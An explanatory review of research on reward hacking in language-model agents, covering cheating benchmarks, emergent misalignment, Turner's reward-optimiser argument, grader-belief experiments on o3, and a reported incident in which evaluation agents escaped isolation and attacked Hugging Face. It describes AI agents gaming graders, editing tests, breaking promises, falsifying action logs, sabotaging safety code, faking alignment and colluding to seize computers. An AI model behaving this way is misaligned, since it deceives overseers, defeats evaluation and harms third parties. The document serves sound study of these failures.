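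Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that optimising a proxy with a capable model is enough to cause reward hacking, even without leaked answers. They turned a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Each world has an observed reward, which is used for training, and some also have a hidden score that measures performance on the intended task. Before training, the models did badly on both.

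In a boat race, the agent gets points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the intended task is to complete laps. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters went back and forth over a single arrow. Their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden score ended near 0, against a maximum of about 50. In another world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 there and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao tried credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and a bonus for randomness, but none of these removed the problem. They attribute this to competent models finding the nearest source of reward at once and never discovering the better strategy.

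For the boat race, their figures suggest a simpler explanation: completing laps earned barely more observed reward than going back and forth. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task, and its observed reward was 24. Exploring further would therefore have gained the trained models very little. The boat race is a clear example of a bad proxy producing bad behaviour without a leak. It is less clearly an example of cheating, because the prompts never told the models what the task was, whereas a coding agent that searches for the official fix has been told to write one. When Çağatan and Zhao told another untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

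Two related DeepSeek models show how much the type of training affects cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after its initial training, took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but went straight into reinforcement learning, took one in 13.9%. OpenAI's older models showed a similar pattern, with 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for the reasoning model o3.

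Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the two models differ in everything after the initial training. R1-Zero got more reinforcement learning, but it also wasn't trained on the examples of good behaviour that V3 learned from. Even if reinforcement learning caused the gap, both explanations predict it.

Thaman made the honest solution harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and cheating rose in all 13 models. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though an increase as small as the second could be chance in a single model. The models may have been weighing effort against reward, or they may have a habit of looking for the answer when they get stuck. Either would explain the result.

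An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving two copies of one base model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one in environments that leak answers and the other in environments where developers have fixed the leaks. Both copies would then face new tasks with a shortcut available. If cheating is a habit learned from leaks, only the first copy should cheat often. If training on any proxy reward leads to cheating, the second should cheat too, and more often the longer it has trained.

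Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran half of this experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking, then gave it unfamiliar tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The habit therefore transfers, but the result doesn't show what a copy trained in sealed environments would have done.

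The habit explanation seems to account better for the differences between current models. All the large developers train capable models to optimise proxies, yet the cheating rates Gray Swan reports range from under 1% to over 60%. According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers also found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and they suspect that training methods are the cause. However, a low rate could mean that a developer trained the cheating out afterwards, rather than that its environments never rewarded it.

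Closing the loopholes helps on either explanation. When Thaman restricted which files the models could read and made the checks stricter, cheating across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating can spread far beyond coding tasks. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, in most runs by training it further on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

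The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to coding rewards. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

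The researchers think the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding it for cheating makes it more like a bad character in general. This suggested a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training say that hacking is acceptable. Changing one line of these instructions cut the other misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. Presumably, the model no longer associates a shortcut with bad character when the instructions allow it.

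The researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose the environments, so the study is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. The remedy also does not stop the cheating, so a developer who wants working code still has to fix the grader.

Later work has found that it matters how a model is told that reward hacking is acceptable. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model had learned to hack. A permissive line in the training prompt is attached to the behaviour that earns the reward, which may be why it worked better than documents given beforehand.

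Khursheed and colleagues tested prohibition instead of permission. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then rewarded it for hacking, and it still learned to hack. Continuing to reward it for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than of the original model's. The rule did reduce hacking on simple written tasks unlike those the model had trained on. But if training rewards what a rule prohibits, the rule may mostly teach the model to cheat less visibly.

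Models can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low rate of cheating by a model working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

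## Whether trained models come to want reward

A model can learn to cheat, or copy cheating from its teammates, without wanting reward. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not in general produce reward optimisers, which he defined as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

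### Turner's argument

Turner starts from the point that the training algorithm uses a reward to strengthen whatever computation led up to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at that moment, so the button press strengthens routines such as "if there is trash ahead, pick it up". After enough presses, the robot steers towards situations where the trash has been put away.

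Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, and it could press the button itself. But doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and a robot that cares about pressing buttons puts away less trash, so this is a bad plan by the robot's current goal. Everitt and colleagues designed agents to judge every plan by their present reward function, and this robot judges plans by its present goal without being designed to. Turner thinks agents would protect most goals in this way, much as people who care about their families have a reason to stay away from heroin.

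He does not dispute the delusion-box argument about AIXI, but doubts that training makes real networks more like AIXI. He also accepts that a robot that bumped into the button early on would learn to press it, as Olds's rats did with their lever. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

Turner argues that training need not produce reward maximisers, though many people find it obvious that it must, since it keeps whatever scores well. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Reward also coincides with other things an agent could want. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red objects.

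This reply shows that training need not produce reward optimisers. It is less reassuring about language models because it depends on reward matching task success during training. In a coding environment with a flawed grader, a model can earn reward without completing the task, and it can do so from the start of training. A model that only wants working code then scores worse than one that wants to pass the tests. Even so, training might produce a habit of looking for leaked answers instead of a general desire for reward.

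### Two objections

One objection is that a simple training algorithm with no model of a game can produce a network that does its own planning. For example, if only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to pull it. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly corrects it. A network that remembers its past rewards and is trained through many such swaps may learn to keep track of which lever gives the reward. After a swap, it might try the old lever about five times, get nothing and switch, with no change to its parameters.

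This refutes the idea that such algorithms can only instil fixed habits. It doesn't show that the network wants reward in Turner's sense, because the whole task in this game is to get the reward, and the network never has to choose between the task and the reward.

The other, more damaging objection is that a language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before it receives its first reward. Turner had assumed that an agent would learn to care about things like trash long before it had any idea of reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But if thinking about what the tests check helps a language model pass them, training will strengthen that kind of thinking.

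Turner has conceded this point and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models are trained on a lot of text about clever AIs that chase reward, and may imitate them. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimiser.

### A test for reward optimisers

In a later essay, Turner argued that the cheating observed in language models is not evidence against his view, because almost all of it is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He added that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model wants reward. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express a desire for reward, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, a repetition of something the model read, or a step towards some other goal.

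He therefore set out what would prove him wrong. Somebody would have to publish a result in which a trained model meets three conditions:

- **Choice.** Offered a clear choice between more reward without the finished task and the finished task without more reward, the model takes the reward over 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- **Origin.** The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the model to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
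- **Tampering.** The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by editing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Unintended solutions to the task don't count.

A stricter version also requires evidence that the behaviour did not come from training text about AI, such as the same result in a model trained without such text.

A model could want reward and still fail the test, because it has no need to tamper if honest work or ordinary gaming already brings the maximum reward. Turner himself notes that researchers lack a reliable way to detect reward optimisation in models that don't tamper.

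Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded steadily worse behaviour, from flattering users about their politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked done. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. By Turner's count, it edited that code in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

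Turner takes this as support, since the model almost never tampered, even after training that led up to tampering step by step. Denison and colleagues were more concerned that the model tampered at all, because they had never rewarded it for editing its reward. Both readings are fair, since the result shows that milder cheating can lead to tampering but gives no sign of a strong desire for reward. The result is also old, and later models have had far more reinforcement learning.

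### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker looks like a well-behaved model as long as its grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

Putting the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. When a grader and its users wanted different things, GPT-5.5 assumed it was being tested and sided with the users. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages written as if the belief were true. These documents described only what each party preferred, not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

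Teaching a model a single new belief about its grader would still leave its motive ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes Python list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops for building lists, may write more of them to please the grader or because it has concluded that users like them too. In early trials, this kind of inference about users spoiled the measurement.

The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs with comprehensions, then

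$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants comprehensions, users want loops}) - R(\text{grader wants loops, users want comprehensions}).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with users, and zero for one that gives both equal weight.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party for each model. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

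They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some longer programming exercises.

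Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

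| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is nearly five times as large at the late checkpoint as at the early one. Differences between percentages tend to be small near 0 or 100, so the researchers usually compare odds. Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one.

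The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but its developers' supposed wish for honesty had little effect when the grader rewarded something else. In one run, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and then made the promise and broke it. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

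Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to alter the test files. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the trained model had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that this model learned to hack less strongly.

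Training on tasks that can be cheated may start by teaching a model a few tricks, but it can also teach the model to pay attention to whatever is grading it. A model that writes comprehensions in its code because it thinks its grader likes them has learned more than a narrow habit of editing test files, which matters for the dispute over why models cheat.

The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. Højmark and colleagues cite some related evidence from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Fable 5's internal activity increasingly distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

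The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward as an end from one that wants it as a means to something else, since Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. A model that wanted reward only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing its grader once the grader lost its power over the model. Turner's claim was only about reward as an end, although his test doesn't distinguish the two motives either.

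The study meets only Turner's origin condition, since the behaviour grew during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model that broke its promise also finished its task, so it never had to give up the task for reward. Some of the researchers' other tests come closer to the choice Turner had in mind, such as the request for an odd number when a grader rewards even ones. In those tests the o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39–42% of runs, well short of 70%. The belief experiments did not test for tampering.

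### Agents that attacked the scoring

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the independent evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks.

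An agent that only wanted the flag could have stopped there, but these agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to make a stolen flag look legitimate. This led them to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. But the two accounts are more similar than they seem. OpenAI also reports that many agents were still attacking days after they had the right flag, because of what they thought the grader required. They were wrong, since OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got the flag, and the extra work did not raise their scores.

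The incident resembles the o3 experiment because the agents had picked up a false belief about their grader. They acted on it for days, even though some of them recognised that they were attacking a third party without permission. This behaviour fits the definition of reward-seeking better than a simple habit of looking up answers does. However, the incident had no comparison group of agents that believed the flag alone was enough.

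Some of the behaviour doesn't look like a desire for one's own reward. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but would help the others learn about the scorer. The sacrifice was often smaller than it seems, because agents that had already seen a stolen flag thought they were disqualified anyway. One recruiter made this argument to an agent, saying that it had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help them. Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help peers, and OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether.

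The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to read much of it. Their investigation also covered events only up to July 13. According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to gain control of some of OpenAI's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

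Of everything reported so far, this comes closest to Turner's tampering condition. Changing an evaluation's settings interferes with the scoring process, as do the agents' earlier attempts to deceive the scorer. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified results in the record of its own actions, though only in small trials. Turner's condition includes deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and the agents seem to have treated the scorer that way, although these were evaluations and the agents were after a score rather than a reward that would train them.

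The origin condition is probably met as well. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced this behavior. Reinforcement may not have been the only cause, since the model had presumably also read about AIs that hack their rewards, but this matters only for the stricter version of Turner's test.

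The choice condition is not met, because the agents rarely had a real choice between finishing the task and going after the score. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent that can't finish its task gives up nothing by going after the score, so its behaviour doesn't show which it would have preferred.
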